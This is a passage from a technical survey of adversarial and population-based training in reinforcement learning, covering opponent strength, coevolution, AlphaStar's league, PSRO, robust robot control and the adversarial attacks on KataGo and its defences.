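Full-strength adversarial training left the learner slightly worse against a new adversary than training with no adversary. The drop was largest in a pole-balancing task with sparse rewards, where the adversary could easily stop the learner from earning any. There, the policy from full-strength training scored 47 against a new adversary, compared with 188 for training without an adversary and 203 for training with a falling temperature. The learning-signal argument predicts this, since a learner that never earns a reward can't tell which actions bring it closer to one.

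The two rows on force show that starting gently isn't enough. One of those methods limited the strength of the pushes, using the same automatic schedule as the falling temperature, and it did badly. A weak adversary that always picks the most harmful push may give the learner too little variety, while a high temperature produces many different pushes. Reddi and colleagues didn't test that explanation directly.

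In another task, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze while the adversary blew wind at it. Trained with the falling temperature, the robot learned to anchor one leg while moving the others, and it could withstand wind four times as strong as in training. Trained against a full-strength adversary, the robot settled on a poor policy and failed to reach the goal.

The adversary is meant to be fully hostile by the end of training. The results therefore support near-level opponents as a way to reach worst-case training, but they don't support stopping at an even match.

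### Rewarding an opponent for losing sometimes

Researchers in evolutionary computing had encountered the same loss of signal earlier. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats. In competitive coevolution, two populations evolve together, and each candidate's score depends on its contests with members of the other population. If every member of one population beats every member of the other, all the candidates within each population have the same score. Selection then can't favor any candidate over another, so both populations change at random. Cartlidge (2004), in *Rules of Engagement*, calls this disengagement.

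Cartlidge and Bullock (2003), in *Caring versus Sharing*, proposed to stop rewarding the stronger side for winning as much as possible. They call the stronger population parasites and the weaker one hosts, and they took the idea from diseases that spread better when they don't kill their victims quickly. Let $x$ be a parasite's score as a fraction of the best parasite's score. Its chance of being copied depends on

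$$f(x)=\frac{2x}{\lambda}-\frac{x^2}{\lambda^2}$$

which is largest at $x=\lambda$. With $\lambda=1$ this is ordinary selection, and the parasite with the most wins does best. With $\lambda=0.75$, a parasite with three-quarters as many wins as the leader gets the top value of 1, and the leader gets 0.89. With $\lambda=0.5$ the leader gets 0.

They tested this on a deliberately simple contest between strings of 100 zeros and ones, won by the string with more ones. Each population had 25 strings, and each string met five random opponents. The parasites had a built-in advantage because 75% of their mutations produced a one, compared with 50% for the hosts. In a typical run with ordinary selection, the populations disengaged twice, the second time for about 250 generations. Both drifted back to the number of ones that mutation alone would give them, about 75 for parasites and 50 for hosts. With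 $\lambda=0.75$ from the start, they stayed engaged for the whole run, and both reached more ones.

Cartlidge made the advantage larger, with 90% of parasite mutations producing a one. Under ordinary selection the populations separated within 50 generations and never recovered, while the moderate setting kept them together. Switching to the moderate setting after they had separated had no effect, because every parasite was already beating every host, so all the parasites had the same score and the formula gave them the same value. A designer therefore has to prevent this loss of signal, since switching to a moderate setting afterwards may not restore it.

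As $\lambda$ falls and selection becomes less severe, the populations tend to settle into what Cartlidge and Bullock call a "sub-optimal but highly engaged" state, in which contests stay close but neither side improves much. The best value of $\lambda$ also varies between problems and during a run. *Autonomous virulence adaptation improves coevolutionary optimization* (2011) presents a later method that adjusts $\lambda$ continuously, which did better than a fixed setting in tests on sorting networks and maze navigation.

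### Eight opponents for a language model

The most direct comparison of opponent strengths uses a language model. Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, trained Qwen2-7B, a small model, on six games: Breakthrough, Connect Four, tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker, Liar's Dice and Nim. Their method, SCO-PAL, has three steps:

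1. The model plays 1,000 games of each kind against a chosen opponent.
2. For every action in every situation, the program counts how often games containing it ended in a win. It labels the action good if the share is above one half and bad otherwise.
3. The model learns to imitate the good actions, and a second round of training then makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely.

The eight opponents were a player that chose moves at random, which was the weakest, the model itself, and six versions of tree search, a standard method that simulates continuations before choosing a move. The tree search versions used between 5 and 1,000 simulations. Before training, the model's win rate, counting a draw as half a win, was 56.6% against the random player, 35.2% against tree search with 5 simulations, and 5.4% against tree search with 1,000.

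Zhang and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on the games against each training opponent. They tested the copies against a random player, tree search with 1,000 simulations, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Self-play gave the largest gain, raising the average win rate against the four test opponents from 32% to 50%, and the win rate against GPT-4 from 28% to 55%. SPIRAL and other projects also use self-play to train language models. Training against tree search gave smaller gains as the search got stronger.

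The variance argument explains only part of this pattern. Ignoring draws, the 56.6% win rate against the random opponent gives a variance of 0.246, close to the 0.25 of an even match, so by this argument the random opponent should have been nearly as useful as self-play. The variance against the weakest tree search is still 0.228. It falls sharply only against the strongest opponents, to 0.051 at a 5.4% win rate.

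Zhang and colleagues also point to the variety of the games. Against much weaker or stronger opponents, the better side kept winning in the same few ways, and the games contained fewer different actions. Self-play produced the most actions and the best balance between good and bad ones. The labelling rule probably adds to the advantage of self-play, because an action counts as good only if it wins more than half the time, and very few actions do against a strong opponent. Comparing each action with the model's usual result against that opponent, as GRPO does within its groups, might have narrowed the gap.

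Zhang and colleagues tested whether the uneven games simply supplied too little data. They took the games against the weakest tree search and repeated randomly chosen examples until the total matched self-play. The win rate fell, and it fell by a further 3% when they matched the numbers of good and bad actions separately. Repeating examples adds no new situations, so the test shows only that copying old data doesn't help. Playing many more games against the stronger opponent might still help, and the test covered only one of the six levels of tree search.

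A strong player was still useful as an example to copy. In a separate experiment, the model learned from the good actions in games between two equally strong tree-search players, and its win rate rose considerably. Players using only 5 simulations were the best to imitate, and stronger ones helped less. Further training by self-play then added 2.4 percentage points against the strongest tree search.

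Self-play left large weaknesses. Against tree search with 1,000 simulations, the model's average win rate rose only from 5.8% to 10.6%, and most of that came from Kuhn poker, a tiny card game. The trained model still lost every game of Connect Four and Nim against tree search. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the process, using earlier versions of the model as opponents, performance improved in the second round and slipped in the third. They suspect repeated training narrowed the model's range of strategies.

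### Even for the wrong reasons

An even record can hide poor play, as with two players that always play rock. In Cartlidge's example, two populations of chess players take turns playing white. If everyone deliberately loses when playing black, everyone wins half their games and nobody needs to learn chess. The variance of the results over all the games is 0.25, the maximum. But colour decides every result, so the variance would be zero in a group of 16 games played with the same colour.

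In another of Cartlidge's examples, a population learns to predict coin tosses. Half its members always guess heads and the other half always guess tails. Each is right half the time against a fair coin, which is the best any predictor can do, but an opponent that knew which kind it faced could beat it every time. Cartlidge calls such outcomes mediocre stability.

Deliberate losing is easy to notice, but a blind spot that both players share is much harder to detect. Suppose a learner leaves a piece undefended in some type of position, and the copy it trains against never takes the piece. The mistake doesn't affect the results, so training doesn't push the learner to correct it, and the games stay even. Matching the players' strength can't help, because the opponent's failure to take the piece has nothing to do with its strength. Self-play left the Go program KataGo vulnerable to adversaries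 that amateurs can beat.

Less severe opponents may sometimes make these stable but poor outcomes less likely. Cartlidge and Bullock tested this in a matching game that rewards all-round strategies but where populations easily split into groups of specialists. Giving extra credit for beating opponents that few others can beat, a common remedy for lack of variety, tended to encourage the split. Rewarding moderate success helped prevent it in the cases they tried. But that method works by changing which members of an existing population survive, so it can't penalize a mistake that no member can exploit.

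Someone therefore has to supply an opponent that can exploit the blind spot. If that opponent wins every game, the even weighting gives it no chance of being picked, because the learner's win rate $x$ is 0 and so $x(1-x)$ is 0. Suppose the learner wins 70% of its games against each of 99 old opponents and loses every game to one new one. Random choice would pick the new opponent 1% of the time. The hard weighting would pick it 3% of the time with $k=1$, 10% with $k=2$ and 55% with $k=4$. Vinyals and colleagues give this as a reason for using the hard weighting, since an opponent with a rare but effective strategy would otherwise have little influence on the learner.

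The hard weighting gives the learner games against the new opponent, but if the learner loses them all, comparing the results teaches it nothing. A designer could save copies of the opponent as it learns and train the learner first against copies that beat it only some of the time. Raising the opponent's temperature would have a similar effect. Both methods need an opponent that has found the learner's weakness, and self-play may never produce one.

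## The case for a varied set of opponents

A designer who doesn't know where a learner is weak can train it against many different opponents, hoping that one will expose the weakness. Any single opponent, weak or strong, may lose to a narrow trick that works on nobody else. In games with cycles, like rock-paper-scissors, a learner that can beat one opponent may still lose to another.

*Does DQN really learn?* (He, Rammohan and colleagues, 2022) describes a learner trained to play the video game Pong only against the game's built-in opponent. The learner won easily by discovering a "kill shot", aimed high or low, that this opponent could never return. But within about a million steps, a new opponent trained against the learner was beating it by the maximum margin in 21-point matches.

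He and colleagues then trained other learners against earlier versions of themselves. One method drew opponents from a pool of the five latest saved versions, and the other used only the immediate predecessor. Both produced policies that were much harder to beat, after little more than half as much training. Their networks also contained better information about where the ball would land, which suggests that they had learned more about Pong and less about one opponent. But the pool had no clear advantage over the single predecessor, so the experiment is better evidence for changing the opponent than for drawing from several.

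### Why old opponents stay useful

A pool of opponents matters more in a game where strategies beat each other in a cycle. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where self-play can keep cycling through the same strategies, as alternating training did in matching pennies.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method from 2017, avoids this by keeping the old policies. It plays all the policies in its set against each other, works out the equilibrium mixture for a game in which players can only choose from that set, and trains a best response to the mixture. The best response then joins the set. In rock-paper-scissors it works like this:

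| Policies in the set | Equilibrium mixture | Best response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rock | Always rock | Paper |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Nothing earns more than 0 |

After the second step, rock is still worth keeping, even though it loses every round to paper, because it is the only policy that beats scissors. If the designer deletes it, the set becomes paper and scissors, the equilibrium is to always play scissors, and the best response is rock again.

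Training against old opponents can also force a learner out of a cycle. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move that beat the other three. A learner that only has to beat its latest opponent can cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever without finding it. A learner that has to beat all three with the same move must play the fourth, because no other move beats them all.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* proves a general version of this. It considers games whose policies fall into layers, where every policy in a higher layer beats every policy in a lower one and cycles occur only within a layer. If the population contains a whole layer, a policy that beats every member must come from a higher layer, so training has to make progress.

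In a large game, a layer can contain too many policies to collect them all. The same paper proves that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ policies. The proof uses players that identify themselves through their early moves and then win or lose on purpose, according to a prearranged table. Such players are weak, and the paper predicts much smaller cycles among strong players, which would also reduce the population needed.

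To test this, the researchers sampled about 1,000 policies from each of several games and simulated learning by repeatedly replacing the oldest member of a population with a policy that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling, but those above a critical size reached the strongest policies in almost every experiment. In an artificial, purely cyclic game, no population was large enough. The simulated learner picked from a list of existing policies, which is easier than training a new one. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) tested the same idea on real chess data and found that the size of the largest group of policies involved in cycles did not always predict the population size needed.

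But a varied population protects the learner only if its members adapt to the learner's weaknesses, or if training gives extra weight to the members that beat it. In a population of four, for example, two players might always play rock, one always paper and one always scissors. If the learner meets a random member each round and can't tell which, it faces the same odds as against the rock-heavy opponent from earlier. Its best response is still to always play paper, which loses every round to the scissors player.

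### AlphaStar's league

To train AlphaStar, Vinyals and colleagues started each of 12 agents from a policy that imitated human games, then trained them together in what they call a league. Including saved copies of these agents, the league eventually contained almost 900 players.

| Agents | Opponents | Return to the human-imitating policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 main agents, one per faction | Current main agents (35% of games), all past players (50%), past main exploiters and old main agents they can no longer beat (15%) | Never |
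| 3 main exploiters | Current main agents, or older versions of them if the exploiter is losing badly | After every saved copy |
| 6 league exploiters | All past players | 25% chance after each saved copy |

A main exploiter joins the league as a frozen opponent once it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after a time limit. The main agents then have to learn to beat it. League exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the league can beat.

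An exploiter can be useful even if it is weak in general. DeepMind compares exploiters to friends who help a StarCraft player practise against particular strategies, without trying to become good at everything themselves. No agent in the league trains specifically to beat the league exploiters, so they can use strategies with obvious weaknesses. As training went on, the main exploiters performed worse, while the main agents improved against a separate set of opponents that followed particular human strategies. Vinyals and colleagues take both as signs that the main agents were becoming harder to exploit.

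They also tested smaller leagues in the one-map experiment described earlier, where main agents alone reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Each addition also helped the league as a whole hold up better against a rival that could choose the best mixture of its own players, with scores on this measure rising from 6% to 35% to 62%.

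The gains are large, but the comparison favours the full league in two ways. The larger leagues used more computation, because each exploiter is another agent to train. The opponents used for the ratings also included 20 league exploiters from an earlier full league, and only agents in the largest test league had trained against that kind of player.

Much of the variety also came from human games. During training, agents sometimes received a bonus for following an opening from one of these games. Without that bonus, the rating in the main-agent experiment fell from 1,540 to 1,400. With no human data, the rating was 149, below the 936 of a policy that only imitated people. DeepMind explains that some strategies are easier to improve than others, so a learner without human guidance concentrates on those and abandons the rest before it has learned to play them well.

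Later projects had mixed success with the league design. *TStarBot-X* (2020) reports a smaller version with one main agent and four exploiters. The main agent kept improving, but the league's variety and strength stayed very limited. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gives each exploiter a specific goal, which made the exploiters much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's.

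A league can also discard useful players. Murgoci and colleagues keep a fixed-size league for their poker agent, and a new version replaces the lowest-rated member if it is rated higher. That rule could remove a specialist that loses to most players but beats the current agent. Their agent also trains against a separate collection of its past versions and against the hand-written weak players, which should make removing a specialist less harmful.

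### Several adversaries for one robot

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, applied the idea to simulated robots. They give the example of a robot walking east while an adversary blows wind at it from the north or the south. Suppose the wind is $w=+1$ from one side or $w=-1$ from the other, the robot leans by an amount $x$ to compensate, and its penalty is $(x+w)^2$. Against an adversary that always chooses $w=+1$, the robot learns $x=-1$ and pays nothing. If the wind then changes sides, the penalty is 4, and if the wind stops, it is 1. Against two adversaries, one on each side and equally likely, the average penalty is

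$$\tfrac12(x+1)^2+\tfrac12(x-1)^2=x^2+1$$

The robot does best with $x=0$. It pays 1 whichever way the wind blows, and nothing when there is no wind.

The robot needs to practise against wind that stays on one side for a whole run, without knowing in advance which side. A single adversary that picks a random direction at every moment wouldn't provide this, because its pushes would roughly cancel out. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore picked one adversary at random from a population at the start of each run, and it pushed the robot until the run ended. Each adversary learned only from the runs in which it took part. The adversaries differed only because of their random starting weights and the randomness of training.

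For the swap test, they repeated the training with different random seeds and then paired each robot with adversaries from the other runs. Robots trained with a single adversary scored well against their own but very badly against those from other runs, so their good scores at the end of training were a poor guide to how easy they were to exploit. Robots trained with three adversaries generally did well against adversaries from any run.

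Vinitsky and colleagues also changed the friction of individual body parts, which the adversaries had never done. The table gives average rewards on those tests.

| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-legged hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Four-legged "ant" | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Training against a population of adversaries helped the hopper a great deal and the half-cheetah somewhat. For the ant, the difference between one adversary and several was tiny. In a further experiment with up to 11 adversaries, the hopper's results improved as the number rose to three, then generally declined.

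A single adversary barely helped the half-cheetah and, on another set of tests, slightly harmed the hopper. Pinto and colleagues had found clearer benefits from one adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect this was because Pinto's team had carefully chosen where the adversary could push.

Several adversaries may pass the swap test because they are weaker. The total amount of training was the same in every version, so each of three adversaries got about a third as much practice as a single one. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and point to the better results under changed friction as evidence of a real improvement. Those tests didn't use adversaries, so they address part of the concern. But they don't show that variety caused the improvement, because training against a weaker adversary can itself produce a better policy, as Reddi and colleagues found when they started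 theirs at random.

In the swap test, robots also faced only adversaries from the same kind of training. The robots trained with three adversaries never faced the fully trained single adversaries. Their scores were also averages over three adversaries, which could hide a bad result against one. In a fairer test, every robot would face a new adversary with the same training budget.

Vinitsky and colleagues also trained robots by varying mass and friction directly, with no adversary. This worked best for the ant and the hopper, but the half-cheetah scored only 3,656, well below its score when trained with no variation. Like the always-paper player, it had specialised despite practising under varied conditions, and it ran well at low friction but badly elsewhere. Training with a different range of friction fixed the problem.

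### A robot that chases

Tang, Tan and Harada (2020), in *Learning Agile Locomotion via Adversarial Training*, wanted a simulated four-legged robot to learn quick turns. They had it chase a floating dot that learned to escape. The training ran in three generations:

1. The robot learns to reach a dot that stays still.
2. Eight new escapers train against the robot. Four join the training set and four are kept for testing. The robot then trains against randomly chosen members of the training set, including the still dot.
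3. Another eight escapers train against the improved robot and are divided in the same way. The robot trains again on the enlarged set.

Each escaper started with random weights and a slightly different rule for how close counted as caught, to encourage different tactics. Some ran in circles, while others waited for the robot to come close and then dodged sideways so it ran past.

| Training | Caught unseen escapers | Caught targets on winding paths |
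| --- | --- | --- |
| Set of escapers | 98% | 97% |
| One escaper | 51% | 65% |
| Still targets placed in front | 30% | 61% |

The robot trained against one escaper had seen only the sideways dodge. It learned to run fast, which works well against that dodge, but it couldn't turn sharply when a target followed a curve.

The 98% figure is evidence of generalisation, but much weaker evidence of robustness. The test escapers came from the same procedure as the training ones, and they had learned to avoid only earlier versions of the robot, not the finished one. The winding paths were a more independent test because they came from a formula instead of a learned escaper, and the advantage was still large on them.

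### Populations against trained attackers

In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) trained a learner in each of two small games against $n$ opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. The opponents trained while the learner stayed fixed, then the learner trained against all of them, and the cycle repeated. Every opponent got as much training as the learner, 25 million steps, so a larger population didn't mean less practice for each member. They then froze the learner and trained a new attacker against it for up to 50 million steps, measuring robustness by how much training the attacker needed to beat it.

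In Laser Tag, where two players try to hit each other with light beams on a grid with obstacles, attackers beat the average self-play policy in fewer than 15 million steps. Training against populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents generally increased the number of steps an attacker needed, though the results were noisy and the later increases were smaller. With 80 opponents, an attacker needed almost twice as many steps as against the self-play policy.

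That protection required much more training, because training one learner and $n$ opponents takes $n+1$ times as many steps as training the learner alone. The version with 80 opponents used about 2 billion steps in total, while the attacker still needed fewer than 30 million. Czempin and Gleave argue that the extra training can be worthwhile if the defender has plenty of computing power and can limit how often outsiders play against the policy.

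The result also depends on how long the attacker trains. Attackers that kept training eventually beat the population-trained policies on average, while attackers trained against self-play policies got worse on average after about 20 million steps. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training an attacker against self-play policies is less stable. Population training therefore looks better than self-play when measured by the time to a first successful attack, but worse when measured by the attacker's final score.

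In the other game, Simple Push, one player must work out which of two landmarks the other is defending. Training against two opponents made the learner significantly more robust than self-play did, and training against 16 was no better. Simple Push has only a few broad strategies, while Laser Tag allows many variations. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends more on the number of strategies than on the size of the game. Vinitsky's adversaries could only add small pushes to the robot's movements, which may be why three were enough there.

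### Paying for variety

A league for a large game needs far more computation. Each of AlphaStar's 12 agents ran on 32 of Google's machine-learning chips for 44 days, or about 17,000 chip-days for the whole league. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, note that a system that got comparable results with less computation still needed 144 graphics processors and about 13,000 ordinary processors for 57 days. Exploiters become a bottleneck as the main agent improves, because each new weakness takes longer to find.

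Bairamian and colleagues speed up the search by letting the exploiter use the main agent's own judgement. If $s'$ is the position after the exploiter's move and $Q_{\text{main}}(s',b)$ is the main agent's estimate of its future reward from action $b$ there, the exploiter's reward is

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)-\alpha\gamma\max_b Q_{\text{main}}(s',b)$$

The extra term disappears when the game ends. It rewards the exploiter for reaching positions that the main agent rates as bad for itself, so the exploiter doesn't have to wait for the final result. The exploiter learned faster with this term in tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, a boxing game and the commercial fighting game *For Honor*. But a blind spot is often a position that the main agent wrongly rates as good, and the extra term steers the exploiter away from those positions. Keeping $\alpha$ small limits the problem. In Connect Four, where the opponent's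 estimates were poor, an exploiter that relied entirely on them failed to learn.

*DiffFP* (2025) points out that a limited budget forces designers to stop training each best response early, which fills the population with half-trained opponents. A learner can beat these opponents without fixing its own weaknesses.

Opponents may also turn out nearly alike. Eighty opponents with different starting weights could still converge on a few strategies, and Czempin and Gleave ask whether fewer opponents would do if training pushed them apart. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one way of doing this. It trains opponents one after another and adds a bonus for behaving differently from those already trained:

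$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi)+\alpha\,D(\pi,\bar\pi)$$

Here $J$ is the opponent's ordinary reward, $\bar\pi$ is the average behaviour of the earlier opponents, and $D$ measures how far the new opponent's actions differ from that average. A larger $\alpha$ gives a more varied set of opponents. But an opponent can earn the bonus through differences that don't affect the contest, or by playing badly in an unusual way. Neither would expose a new weakness in the learner.

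Even a good set of opponents needs a sensible rule for how often to use each one. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) constructs games with 100 actions per player and designs each game to defeat a particular weighting rule. A rule chosen for each game could reach equilibrium within three rounds of PSRO, but a designer wouldn't know that rule in advance.

In recent experiments, policies trained with league training and PSRO could still be exploited. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies from several two-player training methods with one trained in a single-player setting. Almost all the two-player policies were harder to exploit than the single-player one, but a newly trained exploiter eventually beat each of them in more than half its games, so none was close to an equilibrium.

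## Does a defence against known opponents work against new ones?

A learner that beats every adversary it trained against may be robust, or it may only have learned to beat those particular adversaries. We can't use the minimax guarantee to tell which is true in a large game, because training finds only an approximate solution. The learner's robustness therefore depends heavily on how well each defence it learned works against other attacks.

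Suppose an attacker finds a weakness, the designer trains the learner until it is gone, and this training also removes a share $g$ of the weaknesses that remain. After $n$ rounds, the share left is

$$(1-g)^n$$

An attacker needs only one weakness. If each round removes a share $g$ of the weaknesses that remain, nine rounds leave 0.2% of the original weaknesses when $g$ is 50%, 63% when it is 5%, and 91% when it is 1%.

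The most thorough tests of this come from the board game Go, where conditions favour the defender. The best programs are far stronger than any human, and an attacker can only make legal moves. The game is also zero-sum, so a perfect player would not have to sacrifice any guaranteed score to be robust.

### Go and KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. Players may pass, and the game ends when both pass in a row. The player who controls more of the board wins.

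KataGo is a free program that learned Go mainly through self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses both to look ahead. With no search, the 2022 version was about as good as a top-100 European player, and with 4,096 search steps per move it was much stronger than the best humans.

### Beating KataGo without playing well

Wang and colleagues froze the 2022 version and trained adversaries against it. They could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see the numbers inside it. Their training differed from self-play in three ways:

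- The adversary learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo and not to copy it.
- When the adversary searched ahead, it took KataGo's replies from KataGo's network instead of assuming that KataGo would play as it did.
- Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo. Each time the adversary won often enough, it moved on to a later version or one with more search.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It left a few stones in KataGo's territory, which stopped that territory from counting under the computer rules. KataGo passed anyway, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead. The adversary won 99.9% of its games this way against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

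A new adversary trained against the patched KataGo found a more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large group that forms a closed ring around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

This cyclic adversary won 97% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 search steps a move. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million steps, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Its training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. (A later estimate puts this at 10%.)

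The adversary loses to human amateurs because it trained only against KataGo. Like the player that always picks paper, it is close to a best response to one opponent but easy for others to beat. It learned to reach positions that KataGo misjudges, and training gave it little incentive to learn anything else. An amateur captures the stones inside the ring before the ring is in danger, and the adversary has no good alternative plan. Giving it more than 600 search steps a move didn't help, which suggests that its success depends little on reading ahead.

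The weakness extends beyond one sequence of moves. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert also won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone.

### KataGo's own defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, KataGo without search beat the known adversary in 94.1% of games, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the defended networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 search steps, using a slightly different cyclic attack.

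Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) continued the contest against later versions in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The table gives training in GPU-days, each equal to one day of computing on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor.

| KataGo version | Adversary's extra training | Adversary's wins at 4,096 steps | Wins with deeper search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2023 | 1,155 GPU-days | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 steps |
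| December 2023 | 1,098 GPU-days | 65% | 27% at 65,536 steps |
| May 2024 | 293 GPU-days | 75% | 56% at 65,536 steps |

The figures show that KataGo still had the cyclic weakness after more than a year of this training. Their rise doesn't prove that KataGo became easier to exploit, because each row has a different adversary.

Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 version. In what they call the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture, because Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier board position. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives a marker for moves that this rule forbids. The attack won 91% of games at 512 steps, with 6% as much training as KataGo.

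Wu then added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to KataGo's training. By May 2024, the gift adversary won none of its 200 games at 512 steps, and the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 steps had fallen from 65% to 3%. But the new adversary in the last row of the table then beat this version most of the time.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo spent well under 1% of its training games on adversarial positions, so it may simply have needed more practice. Tseng and colleagues tested this with a separate copy of the 2022 network:

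1. They trained the defender until its results stopped improving. It played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself.
2. They froze the defender and trained the adversary against it, starting from the previous adversary. This continued until the adversary was winning most games at a chosen level of search or had used up its budget.
3. They returned to the first step, and completed nine rounds in all.

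With 256 search steps, the defender soon won over 95% of games against the adversary it was training with, and it could still beat the earlier ones. Forgetting therefore doesn't explain the later results. The training data also included games from every earlier round. However, the defender's win rate rarely reached 100%, even against opponents that play Go badly, and it kept losing when it used very little search.

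Tseng and colleagues then tested the final defender against three adversaries it had not trained against. One was the ninth-round adversary, which trained against the final defender after the defender's training had ended. The other two trained separately, without access to the earlier defenders.

| Adversary | Training, as a share of the defender's | Wins at 512 steps | Wins at 4,096 steps | Wins at 65,536 steps |
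| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ninth-round adversary | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Fresh adversary, from an early non-cyclic version | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Fresh adversary, from the original cyclic one | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |

All three used cyclic attacks. The first fresh adversary found one even though it started from a version that had not yet learned any. It gets the defender to link parts of its ring with bamboo joints, a normally reliable shape made of two pairs of stones with a gap between them. It then threatens to cut one of the joints. The defender protects the joint when it should be capturing stones, and loses the whole ring on the next move.

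### What the defence achieved

Tseng and colleagues measure one kind of robustness by how much training an attacker needs. If $C(T)$ is the cost of a training method $T$, and $w_T(\pi)$ is how often the resulting adversary beats policy $\pi$, then the robustness of $\pi$ at the 50% level is

$$R(\pi)=\min_{T\,:\,w_T(\pi)\ge 0.5} C(T)$$

The adversary can use at most as much computation per move as $\pi$. Nobody can try every training method, so an experiment that finds a successful attack gives only an upper limit on $R(\pi)$.

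By this measure, the final defender is still easy to attack at 512 search steps, where an adversary with under 5% as much training won 81% of games. The defence probably helped at deeper search. At 4,096 steps, both fresh adversaries stopped improving at win rates of 4% and 5%, while the original adversary had won 97% of games against the undefended network. The ninth-round adversary did much better, but it and its predecessors had used about 7,300 GPU-days, compared with about 2,200 for the original adversary.

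A strong attack could take fewer than those 7,300 GPU-days, since the last round of attack took only about 1,000 of them. Progress is also hard to predict. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. A fresh adversary that has stopped improving may be permanently stuck or may be close to a similar jump. The 42% result at 65,536 steps shows that there is still a better strategy for it to find.

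Extra search also helped the defender less than it should have. Tseng and colleagues compared how the defender did against the adversaries with how it did against a copy of itself that had a fixed amount of search. The defender needed more search to overcome the strongest adversary than to overcome the copy, although the copy is much better at Go.

The defence made the network weaker in ordinary play. The undefended 2022 network beat the final defender in 66% of games, with 4,096 steps each. Some of this weakness may have other causes, because Tseng and colleagues also switched off several of KataGo's usual training features to keep the experiment simple.

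Over the nine rounds, training the defender took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as many. Fixing a known weakness therefore takes much less compute than finding one. A designer who wants to fix unknown weaknesses has to do both, and an outside attacker can choose where to look after the defender is finished.

### A different kind of network

The cyclic attack also works on other strong Go programs, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt. Those with public designs all use convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points layer by layer. Such networks might have trouble recognising that a long chain of stones closes into a ring.

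Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can directly relate any part of the board to any other. It learned from self-play and reached roughly the level of top human players at 32,768 search steps. The original cyclic adversary, which had not trained against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 steps. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 steps. The transformer also evaluated rings incorrectly on boards as small as 11 by 11.

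This makes it unlikely that convolution alone is the cause. But the transformer was trained for only 563 GPU-days, compared with about 21,700 for the 2022 KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper one would do better.

Some evidence suggests that the network's design matters. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that mixes convolution with transformer layers. On 24 recorded games from Wang and colleagues' attack, the mixed network cut the estimated chance of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. The adversary in those games was trained against a different network, so the result doesn't show how well the mixed network would resist an adversary trained against it. The defended versions of KataGo also did well against old attacks.

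### Why the lessons did not carry over

Self-play can explain how the weakness arose, because KataGo and its copy make the same error with rings and neither exploits it. Tseng and colleagues consider this a likely cause, since the affected programs learned in similar ways. But self-play can't fully explain why the defence failed, because in nearly a fifth of its games the defender faced an opponent that did exploit the error.

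The other 82% of games may have limited the defender's progress. But in preliminary tests, networks often became much weaker at ordinary Go when self-play made up 80% or less of their training data. A larger share of games against the adversary would probably have weakened their ordinary play further.

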